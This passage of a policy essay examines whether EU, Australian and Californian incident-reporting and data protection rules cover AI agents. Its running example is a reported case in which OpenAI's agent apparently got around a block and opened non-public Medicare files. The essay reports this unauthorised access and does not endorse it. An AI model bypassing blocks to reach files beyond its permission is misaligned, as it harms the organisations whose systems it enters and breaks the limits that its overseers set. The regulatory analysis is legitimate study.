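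The rules work less well when an agent opens non-public files that contain no personal data, as OpenAI's agent appears to have done in the Medicare case. The EU and Australia have several reporting duties, but most apply only when personal data or serious harm is involved.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom and when | Does it cover these files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The controller | The data protection authority, within 72 hours | No, because they contain no personal data |
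| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | The organisation affected, if the directive covers it | The national cybersecurity authority or response team: a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 | Only if the incident is significant, for example because it could severely disrupt services |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | The market surveillance authority, usually within 15 days | No, unless the agent is high-risk and the incident is serious |
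| Australia's data breach scheme | The organisation holding the data | The privacy regulator and the people affected, after an assessment that should take no more than 30 days | No, because they contain no personal data |
| Australia's critical infrastructure law | The organisation responsible for the infrastructure | The Australian Signals Directorate, within 12 or 72 hours depending on the impact | Only if the law covers the system and the access had a relevant impact |

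According to the German engineering association VDE, deployers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authority.

None of the rules in the table clearly requires an agent's developer to notify an organisation when the agent has opened its files. NIS2 and the Australian infrastructure law require the affected organisation to report incidents, but it may not know that one has happened. A strict reporting deadline for Services Australia would not have shortened the delay in the Medicare case, because the agency could not report an incident it had not detected.

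Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these incidents by their outcomes, such as death, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Reading some statistics and file names would probably not qualify. It is unclear how far the duty covers a model that a developer is still testing internally.

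The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models comes closer. Under it, developers should report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days. It is debatable whether an agent that gets around a block while looking for statistics has carried out a serious breach. Developers would send the report to the AI Office, which would then have to decide whether to warn the affected organisation.

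California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Its definition of these incidents focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover the Medicare access either. Australia has so far agreed only to consider mandatory reporting. A useful rule would apply whenever an agent gains unauthorised access, whatever the files contain, and would require the developer to contact the affected organisation directly.

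### Do agents fit data protection law?

Legal scholars and regulators disagree about whether data protection law can cope with agents. *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, by Minssen, Fenwick and Jurcys, argues that the two are increasingly mismatched. According to the paper, consent and purpose limitation become "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine in advance what an autonomous agent will intend, and the distinction between personal and non-personal data collapses when agents draw on so much context.

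Regulators mostly take the opposite view. AEPD acknowledges that agents can extend processing to more data, more people and new purposes, but attributes these problems to how organisations configure agents, not to anything inherent in the technology. The ICO accepts that developers and deployers lack full control over an agent's behaviour, but points out that they still decide whether to deploy it. Lawyers at Covington, writing in Inside Privacy, read AEPD's guidance as confirming that greater technical autonomy does not reduce legal responsibility. They also cite the Dutch data protection authority's February 2026 warning that organisations remain fully accountable for highly autonomous agents with broad access.

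The regulators have the stronger case on responsibility. Under the GDPR, the relevant purpose is the one the controller has set, so it doesn't matter whether an agent has intentions of its own. The company can define the purpose of the Lisbon report before the run even if it cannot predict each search. If the assistant uses the data for something else, the company has failed to control it, which the law already covers.

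The claim about personal data is partly right. A booking code that reveals little on its own can become sensitive when an agent connects it with a named person and a clinic. But the GDPR's test for personal data already includes whether someone could reasonably identify a person by combining information, so the boundary between personal and other data has always depended on context. Agents can combine information with less effort and in ways that are harder to foresee, which makes the test harder to apply but not meaningless.

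The mismatch argument is more convincing about whether organisations can comply in practice. Building legal duties into the assistant's design works reasonably well for access, because permissions can keep the assistant out of most of the bank account. It works less well for compositional leakage, which even special training only partly reduced in TOP-Bench, so choosing a design intended to meet a legal duty is not enough to meet it.

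The two sides therefore disagree most about what to do when an agent is useful but its operator cannot keep it within the rules. If existing duties are enough, the operator must restrict the agent or not use it for that task, however much time it would save. Those who think the law does not fit these agents could reply that it would then forbid many general-purpose assistants people already use, or that regulators would not enforce it. Changing the law to allow those assistants would shift some of the risk to people who never agreed to it.

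The colleague who wrote about the taxi is one of those people. The company could protect her by letting the assistant read only mail from hotels, airlines and taxi firms. The assistant would then miss any receipt she forwarded, and the employee would have to add it by hand.
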